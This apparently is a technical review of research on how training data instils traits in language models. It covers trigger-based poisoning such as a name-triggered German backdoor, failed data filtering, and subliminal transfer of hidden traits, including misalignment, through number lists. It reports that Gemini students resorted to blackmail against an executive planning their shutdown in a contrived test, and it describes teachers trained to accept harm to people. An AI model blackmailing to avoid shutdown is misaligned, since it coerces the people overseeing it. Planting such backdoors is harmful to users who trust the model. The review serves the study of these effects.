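Clarke and colleagues explain the effect with ridge regression, whose penalty here keeps the student close to the original model. Suppose that each poisoned example shows an amount θ of the trait, and that the student can attribute it to two features: the task (continuing a list of numbers) and the trigger (the name Michael). Call the amounts attributed to them *b*_task and *b*_trig. Leaving out random noise, the student minimizes

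$$n_p(\theta - b_{\text{task}} - b_{\text{trig}})^2 + (a + q\,n_c)\,b_{\text{task}}^2 + c\,b_{\text{trig}}^2$$

Here *n*_p is the number of poisoned examples and *n*_c is the number of clean ones. The first term is the error on the poisoned examples. The constant *a* is the penalty for attributing the trait to the task, and *c* is the penalty for attributing it to the trigger. The researchers assume that *a* is much smaller than *c* because a network represents the whole task more strongly than it represents one name, so a small change in the task's coefficient has a large effect on the output.

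Clean examples contain the task without the trait, so they add to the penalty on the task. They don't contain the trigger, so they add nothing to the penalty on the trigger. The number *q* measures how similar the clean examples are to the poisoned ones, from 0 for unrelated data to 1 for the same task.

Setting the derivatives to zero, and writing *r* for the part of θ that the student fails to fit, gives

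$$n_p\,r = (a + q\,n_c)\,b_{\text{task}} = c\,b_{\text{trig}}$$

The three parts *r*, *b*_task and *b*_trig add up to θ. An everyday chat prompt can contain Michael's name but not the number task, so only *b*_trig affects the student's answer to it. Dividing *b*_trig by θ gives the share of the trait that appears in chat:

$$L = \frac{1}{1 + \dfrac{c}{n_p} + \dfrac{c}{a + q\,n_c}}$$

In the denominator, the 1 stands for the part of the trait attributed to the trigger, and the other two terms give the sizes of the remaining parts relative to it. The term *c*/*n*_p is the part that the student fails to fit, which shrinks as the number of poisoned examples grows. The term *c*/(*a* + *q n*_c) is the part attributed to the task, which shrinks as the number of similar clean examples grows.

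Clarke and colleagues illustrate this with *a* = 50 and *c* = 1,500. With 5,000 poisoned examples and *q* = 1, the trait divides up as follows:

| Clean examples | Attributed to the trigger (*L*) | Attributed to the task | Not fitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.03 | 0.96 | 0.01 |
| 1,000 | 0.37 | 0.52 | 0.11 |
| 5,000 | 0.63 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| 100,000 | 0.76 | 0.01 | 0.23 |

Without clean data, the student fits the poisoned examples almost perfectly but associates nearly all of the trait with the number task, so none of it shows in a chat about the weather. Adding 100,000 clean examples prevents this, and the student associates most of the trait with the name instead. More clean data would hardly raise *L*, which can't exceed 1/(1 + *c*/*n*_p), or 0.77. With only 400 poisoned examples, that limit would be 0.21, which may be too low for any German to appear. If the clean data is unrelated,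 *q* is 0 and *L* stays at 0.03.

Internal measurements support this account. The researchers calculated how far each student's internal activity had shifted toward German. For comparison, telling the original model to answer in German shifts its activity by 736. In a student trained on poisoned lists alone, the shift was 100 when the prompt mentioned Michael and 51 when it mentioned someone else. We would expect such a weak, fairly general shift if the student had attributed German to the task. In a student trained on the mixture, the shift was 600 for Michael and only about 30 for other names.

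The regression model gets the shapes of the curves right but is less accurate about where they peak. For a training set of fixed size, it predicts a peak at a poisoned share of √*q*/(1 + √*q*), as long as the amount of clean data is much larger than *a*. If *q* is 1, the peak is at 50%. The number lists actually peaked at 30% to 35%, which implies a *q* of only 0.2 to 0.3, even though the clean and poisoned prompts were for exactly the same task. In the bird experiment, the persona was most common when 2% to 15% of the examples were poisoned. That implies a *q* of at most about 0.03, which would mean that modern bird names are almost unrelated to archaic ones.

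Other results contradict the regression model more directly. In the model, poisoned examples alone can never push *L* above *a*/(*a* + *c*), about 0.03, yet Gemma learned to answer in German from poisoned lists alone when there were enough of them. The model also implies that adding more of both kinds of data always raises *L*. But when the teacher was a model that misbehaved only for Michael, a student trained on 4,743 poisoned and 95,257 clean lists gave Michael misaligned answers 70% of the time, compared with 26% for a student trained on 150,000 of each. The equation also leaves out batches and the training algorithm, yet the German effect disappeared completely when the researchers switched from AdamW, which adapts the size of its updates to each parameter, to plain gradient descent.

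Apart from the digit classifier, the experiments used two small language models and quirks that the researchers had planted, mostly with LoRA. Nobody has shown the effect in a large model or with an accidental quirk. It could happen by accident, though, if a developer combined answers from several teachers and one teacher's quirk appeared only with prompts about, say, chemistry. The other teachers' answers would be the clean data, and chemistry would be the trigger.

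### Which curve to expect

The curve's shape depends mostly on whether a trigger marks the quirky examples and whether the test prompts contain it. None of these studies showed a proportional curve across several doses, so the table's row for proportional curves relies on the mathematics of the loss and on a single dose tested in an image classifier.

| Curve | When to expect it | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
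| Flat as clean data increases | A trigger marks the quirky examples, there are enough of them to teach the quirk alone, and the test prompts contain the trigger | Souly and colleagues: 50 to 90 examples were enough in sets of 1,000 to 100,000 |
| Threshold in the count | A trigger marks the quirky examples, but there are very few of them | Souly and colleagues: 100 documents failed and 250 worked; Clarke and colleagues: 400 lists failed and 500 had some effect |
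| Threshold in the share | Narrow bad data competes with good answers to similar prompts, and the test looks for broad misbehavior on unrelated prompts | Wang and colleagues: 25% for health advice, 75% for code; Ouyang and colleagues: between 50% and 75% for financial advice |
| Proportional | Nothing in the prompt predicts the quirk, the test prompts resemble the training prompts, and the temperature is 1 | The loss predicts it; Nakkiran and Bansal's network matched the 30% of cats with wrong labels |
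| Rise and fall as the quirky share grows | A trigger marks the quirky examples, they teach little alone, the clean data closely resembles them, and the test prompts contain the trigger but not the training task | Clarke and colleagues: German answers peaked at a share of about 30% and were absent at 0% and 100% |

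## Swapping the teacher and removing examples in real pipelines

In most of the dose experiments, researchers planted a flaw and measured its effect. Developers usually start with a finished model that has an unwanted habit, and they want to know which training examples caused it. In 2026, two groups working with data from real finetuning pipelines deleted the examples that showed such habits and trained again, but most of the habits survived.

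### Which stage gives Gemini its traits

*SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* (2026), from Google DeepMind's interpretability team, first compared models at different stages of training. The team took copies of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash that had only been pretrained, finetuned them on Google's own SFT data, and gave them the same safety tests as the production models, which had also gone through later stages such as reinforcement learning. One test counted how often a model refused harmless requests, and another how often it cheated when asked to speed up an algorithm. Grading models also looked for unwanted behavior in answers to 50,000 anonymized prompts from real users. The finetuned copies and the production models scored about the same on all of these measures.

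The team concluded that pretraining and SFT together cause most of Gemini's safety-relevant traits. They don't extend this conclusion to other developers' models, and they note that it may change for future versions of Gemini. One reader replied that Google's safety training by reinforcement learning might be weak, which would fit the results equally well. The comparison also can't separate the effects of SFT from those of pretraining, because it didn't include a model with pretraining alone. Reinforcement learning could still matter indirectly if it was used to train the model that wrote the SFT answers.

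### Post-training diffing

In *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?* (2026), Google DeepMind tried to trace three of Gemini's traits to the finetuning data. First, Gemini sometimes doubts that the year is 2026. To measure this, the team wrote 800 prompts asking for summaries of documents from 2026, and a grading model counted the responses that expressed doubt, either in the answer or in the reasoning before it. Second, Gemini sometimes resorts to blackmail in a contrived test, adapted from one in which a model working as a company's email agent finds compromising facts about an executive who plans to shut it down. Third, Gemini tends to express negative emotion when a user repeatedly tells it that it is wrong. The grading model scored this emotion from 0 to 10.

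The team's method, post-training diffing, compares two finetuning pipelines that have different base models, prompts and answers. Only one of them should end in a model with the trait. Here the model with the traits was Gemini 3 Flash, and the other pipeline was Olmo 3's. The steps are:

1. Finetune the pretrained Gemini on Olmo's prompts and Olmo's answers. If the trait appears anyway, pretraining may have fixed it in place, or neither pipeline's prompts may cover the situation.
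2. Keep Olmo's prompts, but use answers from a finished Gemini model. If the trait was absent in the first step and appears now, the answers carry it.
3. Mix the two sets of answers over the same prompts, varying which prompts get which answers, to find the answers that matter.

Training data attribution estimates which examples caused a behavior. Most methods try to predict what would happen if a developer deleted a few examples. This works when the behavior depends on those few, but if any large enough part of the data would produce the behavior, deleting them changes nothing. Swapping the teacher lets researchers replace thousands of answers at once without changing the prompts or shrinking the training set.

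The team drew 10,000 random prompts from Olmo's SFT data and collected four sets of answers. One set was the original answers in that data, written by QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1, and the others came from Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.5 and GLM 5.1. They finetuned a fresh copy of the pretrained Gemini 3 Flash on each set.

The student trained on Gemini's answers expressed doubt about the date and resorted to blackmail, while the student trained on Olmo's answers did neither. With Kimi and GLM included as teachers, those that showed more of a trait still tended to have students that showed more of it. Every run used the same prompts and starting model, so the teachers' answers must have caused the differences.

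However, the students doubted the date less often than their teachers did and resorted to blackmail more often. The higher blackmail rate isn't clear evidence of amplification, because the teachers were fully trained, while the students had seen only 10,000 examples and had none of the later training that might discourage blackmail. Abilities don't transfer in a simple way either. *Learning to Learn from Context* (2026) also gave several teachers identical prompts, and the strongest teacher produced the weakest student.

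Olmo 3 is a poor comparison for blackmail because its reasoning almost never showed that it had noticed the opportunity. Gemini trained on Olmo's answers is a better comparison. It noticed the opportunity slightly less often than the other Gemini students, and it was also the least likely of them to attempt blackmail after noticing. So the choice of teacher affected how likely the student was to act on the opportunity, as well as how often it noticed.

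Negative emotion, by contrast, fell when the prompts changed from Google's to Olmo's, and changing the teacher made little difference. The base model also seems to matter, since Gemini expressed considerably more negative emotion than Olmo after the same training on Olmo's data. The team did not investigate this trait further. Google's prompts might contain situations that provoke frustrated answers, or they might not show how a model should respond to repeated criticism.

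### Swapping answers and dropping prompts

The team next mixed Gemini's and Olmo's answers at random. Doubt about the date rose smoothly as Gemini's share grew, roughly as the proportional baseline predicts. This time the quirk was accidental and came from a real product. The blackmail results were noisier, but blackmail seemed to emerge with fewer of Gemini's answers than a straight line would imply.

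They then chose subsets of prompts that might matter. For doubt about the date, they took the 734 prompts where either model's answer mentioned a date, which was 7.3% of the total. Four training runs gave these results:

| Answers on the 734 date prompts | Answers on the other 9,266 prompts | Doubt about the date |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini's | Olmo's | Appears |
| None (prompts dropped) | Olmo's | Stays about as low as with Olmo's answers throughout |
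| Olmo's | Gemini's | Disappears |
| None (prompts dropped) | Gemini's | Stays about as high as with Gemini's answers throughout |

Blackmail followed the same pattern with a different subset, the 540 prompts where either model's answer involved roleplay.

The last two rows show why filtering works poorly. Deleting Gemini's answers about dates barely helped, because its other answers were enough to produce the doubt. Replacing them with Olmo's answers removed the doubt, even though Gemini still wrote nearly 93% of the training set. A swap removes an answer that might show the trait and also adds one in which the assistant behaves normally in the same situation. Most of the benefit apparently came from the added answers, as the surprise theory predicts.

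If the 734 answers closed the whole gap between the two models, each had about 14 times the effect of an average answer. But the test prompts are also about dates, so the share of date prompts with Gemini's answers is more relevant, and the swap raised that share from 0% to 100%. Random mixing changes it too, because when Gemini supplies half of all the answers, it also supplies about half of those that mention dates. The smooth curve and the subset's strong effect are therefore consistent, and both can be explained without assuming that a few answers have more influence than their share among similar prompts would suggest.

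Blackmail is a better candidate for a disproportionate effect. The team thinks that Gemini learned a general willingness to play roles, and that this leads to blackmail in a contrived scenario. But nearly every subset they tried affected blackmail, especially when they added a little of Gemini's data to Olmo's answers. The smallest subset contained 89 prompts from WildGuardMix, a collection of safety-related prompts, that at least one of the two models had refused to answer. Using Gemini's answers for only those prompts, 0.89% of the mixture, increased blackmail.

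This is one of the most striking results from a realistic pipeline, but it needs replication. Blackmail rates varied erratically in the random mixtures. The team chose WildGuardMix after it stood out in another experiment, which swapped the teacher on one part of Olmo's data at a time, and picking the most promising of many noisy results tends to exaggerate an effect. They reported four runs for most subsets, one for each arrangement of answers, so it isn't clear how much the rate would vary if they repeated the same run.

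### Seven explanations

Before the experiments, the team had listed seven reasons why a trait might survive filtering. The results count against some of them, at least for blackmail and doubt about the date:

| Explanation | Why the trait would survive | Status after the experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Simple generalization | Mild versions escape the filter and teach the stronger version | Possible |
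| Subliminal learning | The answers carry the trait without visible signs of it | Weakened, in the team's view |
| Persona from pretraining | The student learns that it is Gemini and acts as Gemini does in its pretraining text | Simple versions weakened |
| Persona from finetuning | The remaining answers still suggest an assistant with the trait | Possible, with mild support |
| Underspecified prompts | The training prompts don't cover the test situation, so the student falls back on pretraining | Unlikely |
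| Bad prompts | Certain prompts distort the student's behavior, whoever answers them | Unlikely |
| Fixed in pretraining | Any finetuning data would produce the trait | Unlikely |

The last three explanations are unlikely because each implies that changing the teacher should make little difference. The team doubts that the student adopts a single "Gemini" persona because negative emotion did not follow the same pattern as the other two traits. A looser version of the persona selection model is still possible, in which many answers each provide a little evidence about the assistant. The smooth dose curves fit both that version and simple generalization.

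The team argues against subliminal learning as an explanation because the teacher, Gemini 3.1 Pro, and the student, Gemini 3 Flash, started from different parameters. Early examples of subliminal learning mostly required teacher and student to share a starting point. In *Imprinting*, Tang and Yen (2026) show that a hidden trait can sometimes pass between different model families too. They trained one copy of Qwen3-32B to accept a risk of harm to people when this served a business goal, and another to avoid that risk. Both copies then answered the same science and reasoning questions, and the researchers kept only correct answers to questions unrelated to safety.

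Students from other model families still took on their teacher's attitude. In a test that set business goals against human safety, IBM's Granite-4.1-8B avoided harm in 51.5% of scenarios after learning from the cautious teacher and 28.1% after learning from the other teacher. For Qwen2.5-7B, an older model from the same company as the teachers, the rates were 58.7% and 31.0%. The transfer was weaker when the teachers were versions of Mistral-Small-3.2-24B, and Granite's attitude then hardly differed between teachers. The teachers also had no consistent effect on how often their students complied with openly harmful requests. Transfer between different base models is therefore possible but not dependable. Because it is possible, the difference between Google's two Gemini models can't rule out a hidden signal.

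Tang and Yen also found part of the signal in about 2% of the tokens, at points where the two teachers would have chosen different next words. The words were ordinary, such as "how" and "rather". Excluding these tokens from the loss cut the gap between the two Granite students from 23.5 to 9.5 percentage points, while excluding the same number of random tokens did not shrink it. If a trait is spread this thinly across ordinary answers, deleting the few examples that openly show it will not help much. *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?* (2026) likewise reports that filtering out tokens worked much better than filtering out whole examples.

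### Removing examples from Olmo 3

The traits in Google's study were unusual, and using a different teacher could remove them. Rosser and Lee (2026) studied more ordinary habits by looking for differences in behavior between Olmo 3 after mid-training and Olmo 3 after SFT. They found candidates partly by questioning the models and partly with SURF, a search tool from *Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026), which traced unintended behaviors to specific parts of the post-training data.

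Their final list had seven habits: using bold text and other formatting, presenting both sides of an issue, citing ethical frameworks such as utilitarianism, leaning liberal on political questions, favoring the Chinese government's positions, telling users that their feelings are valid, and refusing harmful requests while redirecting the user. They wrote 100 test questions for each habit and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 score the answers.

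Full finetuning was too expensive to repeat dozens of times, so they trained a LoRA add-on for the mid-trained model with seven billion parameters. They used about 25,000 examples, or 1% of Olmo's reasoning SFT data. They then ranked every example by its likely contribution to each habit, using four kinds of attribution:

- A language model, Gemini 3 Flash, read each example and gave it a score.
- A probe, which is a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity, measured how closely the example resembled answers with the habit.
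- Methods adapted from Goodfire, an interpretability company, compared how finetuning had shifted the model's activity on the example with how it had shifted it on questions that bring out the habit.
- A method called EK-FAC used gradients to estimate the example's influence on the model's answers.

For each ranking, they removed the top 10% of examples, retrained, and compared the result with a model trained without a random 10%. They repeated this with 25%. Removing the top-ranked examples generally worked no better than random removal, except for refusal. Removing the examples ranked highest by the probe at first seemed to make the model cite ethical frameworks less often, but that model had barely changed from the mid-trained one in any of its habits, so the training run had probably failed.

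Only about 0.2% of the examples, or 50 out of 25,000, contained "valid" together with a word such as "feelings" or "concern". Yet removing 2,500 examples chosen for their influence on the model's habit of saying "your feelings are valid" did not make it say this any less.

### Would the filters have found the right examples?

A failed filter might mean only that the attribution was bad. To check, Rosser and Lee built a mixture whose harmful source they knew, with 6,000 examples of risky financial advice and 6,000 ordinary chats. A model trained on all of it gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions 18.7% of the time. They then removed half of the examples by each method and retrained. The share of financial examples left in the data follows from their counts:

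| How they chose 6,000 examples to remove | Financial advice left in the data | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 49.7% | 13.9% |
| EK-FAC | 29.2% | 12.2% |
| Comparison of activity shifts | 32.4% | 6.1% |
| Probe | 23.6% | 2.7% |
| Language model's scores | 2.7% | 0% |
| Known source | 0% | 0% |

Filtering can work when one distinct source causes the behavior. The language model removed nearly all the bad advice, and the 163 examples it missed had no measurable effect. Misalignment also seems to depend on which examples remain. Comparing activity shifts left more financial advice in the data than EK-FAC did, but the resulting model was misaligned half as often.

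However, this control was much easier than the main task because bad advice made up half of the mixture and the filter removed half of the data. The control doesn't show that any of the methods could find 50 relevant examples among 25,000.

Another doubt is that the scoring model's instructions seem a strange way to find examples about feelings. The researchers told the model to look for indirect influence, such as deference to the user or reluctance to disagree, and to give most ordinary answers a zero. However, the rubric did describe the habit of mentioning feelings, and the same instructions worked well on the financial advice. A more direct test would be to search for the phrase itself, delete every match and retrain. The published results don't make clear how many of the 50 obvious examples were among the 2,500 that the researchers removed.

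### Bold text and coding problems

A program can find every instance of bold text, which avoids the problem of attribution. Rosser and Lee removed the bold markers from the training data and retrained the model, but the share of answers that used bold did not fall.

This result is harder to explain than the failure of deletion. The stripped examples show the model answering without bold, much as Olmo's answers showed Gemini accepting the date. If the model had learned to match those examples, it should have used less bold on similar prompts. Perhaps the run was too short to overcome what the model had learned earlier, or what it learned from the training prompts did not carry over to the test questions.

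A reader who attempted a quick replication with Claude's help got a different result: removing bold from the right data did reduce the model's use of it. The reader thought the original run had stripped bold only from the coding examples, but Rosser and Lee describe stripping every bold marker in the training data. The replication also found bold in 69% of answers before finetuning, compared with 29% in the original run. The test questions and prompt format may explain that difference. Until someone repeats the experiment with the same data and questions, the bold result is weak evidence.

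Rosser and Lee finetuned one copy of the mid-trained model on coding problems alone and another on science and reasoning problems alone. Both models leaned liberal and presented both sides of issues, as the model trained on everything did, even though neither dataset seems likely to teach liberal politics. They used bold text and said that feelings are valid less often than the fully trained model, and their refusals did not increase.

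For refusal, the researchers also ran the experiment in reverse. They took the quarter of the data that the language model or the probe had ranked highest and added it to the coding problems. The model trained on this mix began refusing harmful requests, and did so more often than the model trained without the top-ranked 10%. Refusal therefore came mainly from examples that the researchers could identify.

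### Teaching a habit and eliciting it

If finetuning on coding problems can bring out a liberal lean, finetuning may not have created it. Before SFT, a model doesn't reliably answer questions and may drift off topic or start writing something else. Finetuning could make it behave like an assistant more often, and habits like this lean could appear as a result because the model already associated them with assistants.

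The difference is easiest to see in a formula. Let *A* mean that the model answers in an assistant-like way. Then

$$P(\text{habit}) = P(A)\,P(\text{habit} \mid A) + P(\text{not } A)\,P(\text{habit} \mid \text{not } A)$$

Finetuning can teach a habit by raising *P*(habit | *A*), the rate of the habit among assistant-like answers, or elicit it by raising *P*(*A*), the share of answers that are assistant-like, without changing that rate. Rosser and Lee found that 14.5% of the mid-trained model's answers were usable assistant answers, compared with 49% after their short finetuning. If 60% of usable answers presented both sides before and after finetuning, and no other answers did, the overall rate would rise from 8.7% to 29.4% even though finetuning had not taught the model to present both sides. Deleting every example with the habit would not change this result, as long as the remaining examples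 still taught the model to act as an assistant.

Rosser and Lee tested this by helping the mid-trained model to stay in its role. In one test, they began its reasoning with "Okay", a common opening in its own reasoning. In another, they counted only its usable answers. These adjustments brought most of the habits closer to their level after finetuning, and for some the gap closed completely. Beginning with "Okay" did not increase refusal at all, however, and refusal, bold text and remarks about feelings still showed a clear gap. These were the same three habits that were weaker after training on coding problems:

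| Habit | After training on coding problems alone | Gap once the mid-trained model acts as an assistant | Removing top-ranked examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | No increase | Remains | Works |
| Remarks that feelings are valid | Weaker than after full training | Remains | No better than random |
| Bold text | Weaker than after full training | Remains | No better than random |
| The other four | Present | Mostly or entirely closes | No better than random |

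They also took answers in which the published Olmo 3 showed a habit, cut each one off just before the habit appeared, and asked both models to continue. The mid-trained model showed most of the habits, but not refusal or remarks about feelings. This test favors the elicitation account, because the opening of the published model's answer sets a tone that the mid-trained model can follow.

The model seems to have learned the remarks about feelings during finetuning, since the mid-trained model rarely makes them, but filtering did not remove them. Elicitation therefore can't be the whole reason that filtering fails. Perhaps the filter missed the relevant examples, or perhaps the model learned a generally warm manner from many examples and the phrase came with it.

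*Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026) offers some support for elicitation from inside the same model, Olmo 3. After about 0.22% of pretraining, the researchers could already extract directions in the model's internal activity that correspond to traits such as flattery, rudeness and evil. Adding those early directions to the finished assistant's activity still made it show the corresponding traits, so finetuning had not built them from nothing. But a model can represent flattery internally without flattering anyone, so the study leaves open how much SFT changes the way the model uses these representations.

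### Short runs and mid-training data

The two main objections to the Olmo study concern where the training began and how long it lasted. Rosser and Lee ran a small imitation of the real pipeline, and their model gave usable answers 49% of the time, compared with 98% for the published Olmo 3. A short run with a LoRA add-on might make a model act like an assistant without teaching it many new habits. In that case, the study would overstate how much of real SFT is elicitation. If the sample is representative, the full dataset has roughly 4,500 examples that call feelings or concerns valid, compared with 50 in the sample, and the number of examples can matter as much as their share of the data. However, the model did learn to refuse requests during the short run.

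The short run also complicates the comparison with random removal. Models that scored lower on the habits often scored lower as assistants too. As Rosser and Lee removed more examples that presented both sides, the habit declined, but it declined just as fast when they removed random examples. Their measurements partly reflected how far each model had progressed toward being an assistant.

The starting model had also already been trained on data much like the SFT data. Olmo's mid-training included Tülu 3, an older collection that Olmo's developers later adapted for part of the SFT set. Kyle O'Brien, of the safety lab Geodesic Research, commented that a meaningful amount of Olmo's mid-training data resembles the final SFT mixture. Deleting examples from the SFT set would therefore not remove similar examples the model had already trained on. A habit that seems to come from general knowledge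 could instead have been learned from demonstrations at that earlier stage.

Rosser and Lee had anticipated this and reran some experiments from the model before mid-training. That model gave usable assistant answers only 0.6% of the time, and starting its reasoning with "Okay" did not help. After four times as much finetuning, it became a coherent assistant with mostly the same habits. Removing the top-ranked examples worked somewhat better than on the mid-trained model, especially when they removed 10% of the data to reduce remarks about feelings. Training on a single kind of data also reproduced the assistant's habits less completely. Mid-training therefore explains part of the result, but filtering was still less effective than Rosser and Lee had expected.

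If a habit was mostly present before SFT, a large amplification ratio overstates the effect of the SFT examples. The habit would come mostly from demonstrations in mid-training or from pretraining text about assistants.

Google's experiments limit this explanation. With the same pretrained Gemini and the same 10,000 prompts, whether the student doubted the date depended on the teacher. Learning to act as an assistant was not enough to bring out the doubt, because the student trained on Olmo's answers learned that too. The answers might still have selected one of several kinds of assistant that Gemini had learned in pretraining, including one that resembles earlier Geminis. That would also be elicitation, but it would depend on which model wrote the demonstrations.

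The choice of traits may explain much of the disagreement between the two studies. Rosser and Lee mostly chose habits that many chatbots share, so almost any assistant data could bring them out. Google chose traits that set Gemini apart from the other teachers, or at least seemed to. In a quick test by a reader of the Google DeepMind post, Google's open Gemma models doubted the date only a little more often than Qwen did. To compare the studies directly, researchers could apply Google's swap to one of Olmo's habits, such as telling distressed users that their feelings are valid. They would start from the model before mid-training, keep all the prompts about distress, and replace the answers with ones from a teacher that offers help without calling anyone's feelings valid. If the habit disappeared after the swap but persisted when the examples showing it were deleted, it would follow the same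 pattern as Gemini's doubt about the date.

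## Traits passed on through data that does not show them

Filtering may have failed to remove Gemini's habits because the teacher model's answers passed them on without visibly showing them. Google's team doubted that this was the cause, but such subliminal learning does occur in experiments, the best known of which use lists of numbers.

### Owls and numbers

In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) told a GPT-4.1 model to love owls and asked it to continue lists of numbers. A typical answer began "285, 574, 384". They discarded every answer that broke a strict format, so the data contained no words. They then finetuned a fresh copy of the same model on the remaining lists, without the instruction to love owls, and asked it about its favorite animal.

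Student models named their teacher's favorite animal or tree more than 60% of the time, according to Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026), a press release for the version of the study in *Nature*. Students whose teacher had no favorite named the same animal or tree 12% of the time. Both groups trained on number lists, so the difference must come from the instruction that gave the teacher a favorite.

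Traits also passed through computer code and through written-out reasoning about math problems. Some of the traits were harmful. In one experiment, the researchers removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666, from lists generated by a misaligned teacher, but the student trained on those lists still produced harmful answers. In another, they kept only reasoning that reached the correct answer and looked harmless. The student again became misaligned, while students of ordinary teachers did not.

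To check whether the filters had missed something, Cloud and colleagues asked language models to classify the data, tested whether a model could pick up the trait from examples in its prompt, and read many examples themselves. None of these methods reliably revealed the trait.

Other researchers have since found more traits that pass from teacher to student. *Subliminal Transfer of Positional Biases in Language Models* reports that a teacher's preference for a particular letter on multiple-choice questions passed to the student in seven of eight models, though the shift ranged from under 0.2 percentage points to about 10. *Beyond Owls* (2026) reports that skills can pass too. A student got better at counting letters after training on the answers of a teacher that was good at it. Its accuracy rose by 16.8 percentage points in one setup and by 32.5 points, to 59.8%, in another. A control student,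 trained on the original model's answers to the same prompts, scored 26.6%.

Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, found that a preference learned from numbers can affect pictures. An image generator that used the student to process its text prompts drew the teacher's favorite animal more often, but it did not pick up the teacher's favorite color or style.

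The student doesn't always learn exactly the teacher's trait. In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, Zhao and Zhong (2026) gave teachers favorites from sets of 30 colors, animals or cities, then measured how much the student's log probability of each answer rose. A teacher whose favorite was emerald could raise "green" more than "emerald". In 678 of 900 cases (about 75%), another answer gained more than the teacher's favorite, compared with about 97% expected by chance. Gains were also larger for related answers, so the students were learning something about the trait, but imprecisely.

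### A theorem about one small step

Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that helps explain these results. Suppose a teacher and student start from the same parameters, and finetuning then changes the teacher's parameters slightly. If the student takes one small gradient step to bring its output on some input closer to the teacher's, the theorem guarantees that this step does not move the student away from the teacher, whatever the input is.

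The argument is short if the student minimizes squared error. Let *J* be the matrix of derivatives that gives the change in the model's output on this input when its parameters change slightly. The teacher's output then differs from the student's by about *J*Δ_T, and with learning rate η the student's parameters move by

$$\Delta_S \approx \eta\, J^\top J\, \Delta_T$$

To see whether the two movements point the same way, take their dot product:

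$$\Delta_T \cdot \Delta_S \approx \eta\, \lVert J\Delta_T \rVert^2 \geq 0$$

*Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) gives a similar derivation for a single step, using the fact that a squared length can't be negative. If a small gradient step increased the teacher's preference for owls, then to a first approximation the student's step can't reduce the student's preference for them.

Suppose a model has only two parameters, and finetuning raised the teacher's by 0.03 and 0.04. On some meaningless input, the model's output is the first parameter minus the second, so the teacher's output is 0.01 lower than the student's. With a learning rate of 0.1, the student lowers its first parameter by 0.001 and raises its second by 0.001. The first parameter moves away from the teacher's value, but the student's overall distance from the teacher still falls, from 0.0500 to 0.0498. On another input, the output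 might be four times the first parameter minus three times the second, in which case teacher and student would give the same output and the student would not change.

The theorem therefore rules out movement away from the teacher but doesn't guarantee much movement toward it. It also assumes a shared starting point, a small change in the teacher and a single small step by the student. Real finetuning takes hundreds or thousands of steps, and the student usually sees sampled text, not the teacher's full set of probabilities. On average, sampled tokens push the student toward those probabilities, so a version of the argument still applies. But any one list of numbers may push the other way, and discarding some of the lists changes the average.

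The owl experiment doesn't quite fit the theorem either. Its teacher was only given an instruction, so it has the same parameters as the student and Δ_T is zero. The theorem directly covers only finetuned teachers, such as one trained on insecure code.

### More than one step

Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, tested whether the argument holds over a full training run. They repeated an experiment by Cloud and colleagues with a small network that classifies handwritten digits. The network had one output for each of the ten digits and three extra outputs with no meaning. The teacher learned to classify digits. The student started from the same random parameters as the teacher but learned only to match the teacher's extra outputs on images of pure noise.

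Although the student was not trained on any digits or labels, it classified 55% of test digits correctly on average, compared with about 10% for guessing. Accuracy ranged from 26% to 76% across runs.

At each step, the researchers compared the direction that would best match the extra outputs with the direction that would best improve digit classification. The two were nearly perpendicular, with an average cosine similarity of 0.0075, but they were slightly aligned on 78% of steps. When the researchers removed the shared part of the update on those steps, the student's accuracy fell to 10%, though it matched the extra outputs as well as before. The overlap was therefore responsible for all of the hidden learning in this small network.

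Students may pick up less of a hidden trait from outputs that people want to copy. In *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (Zhang and Chen, 2026), the teacher confused trousers with sandals in pictures of clothes, and the student learned only from the teacher's outputs on handwritten digits. Almost none of the confusion passed between ordinary convolutional networks. A very narrow student network with one hidden layer confused the two items about 41% as often as its teacher, and wider ones did so less. In the paper's version of the extra-output experiment, transfer also weakened once the teacher had moved too far from the shared starting point for the theorem's approximation to work well.

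### Different base models

At first, traits seemed to pass only between models with a shared starting point. Cloud and colleagues found that numbers from a teacher based on GPT-4.1 nano affected students based on GPT-4.1 nano, but not students based on Qwen2.5. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o could pass preferences to each other, probably because OpenAI had trained both from the same earlier model. *Beyond Owls* also reports a failed transfer to a student based on a different model, Nemotron. The student counted letters correctly 9.5% of the time after training on the teacher's answers, and 9.3% after training on a control teacher's. Nemotron could learn the skill, since direct training on letter counting raised its score to 80.9%.

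The theorem shows that a shared start is enough under certain conditions, but not that it is necessary, so these failures don't follow from it. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (October 2026), Tang, Anand and Paulo reported that a shared start isn't necessary. They used small Pythia and OLMo models that were pretrained but not instruction-tuned. They finetuned teachers to prefer a particular animal, trained students on numbers the teachers generated, and compared each student with a control trained on numbers from the untuned model.

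Because the effects could be tiny, they ran at least a thousand trials in most conditions and counted the students that gave the animal a higher probability than any control student did. In the table, the gain is the rise in that probability over the matched control:

| Teacher and student | Students that beat every control | Median gain among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
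| Pythia, same random start, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Pythia, different random start, same data order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Pythia, both different | 19% | 0.8 points |
| OLMo, same model | 86% | 9.6 points |
| OLMo, same random start, different pretraining text | 37% | 2.1 points |
| OLMo, different random start, same pretraining text | 48% | 3.4 points |
| OLMo, both different | 37% | 2.5 points |
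| Pythia models of different sizes | 18% | 1.9 points |
| Pythia and OLMo | 14% | 2.5 points |

The "random start" is the set of parameters a model has before pretraining. The theorem's assumption is about the parameters at the start of finetuning, so only the two same-model rows meet it.

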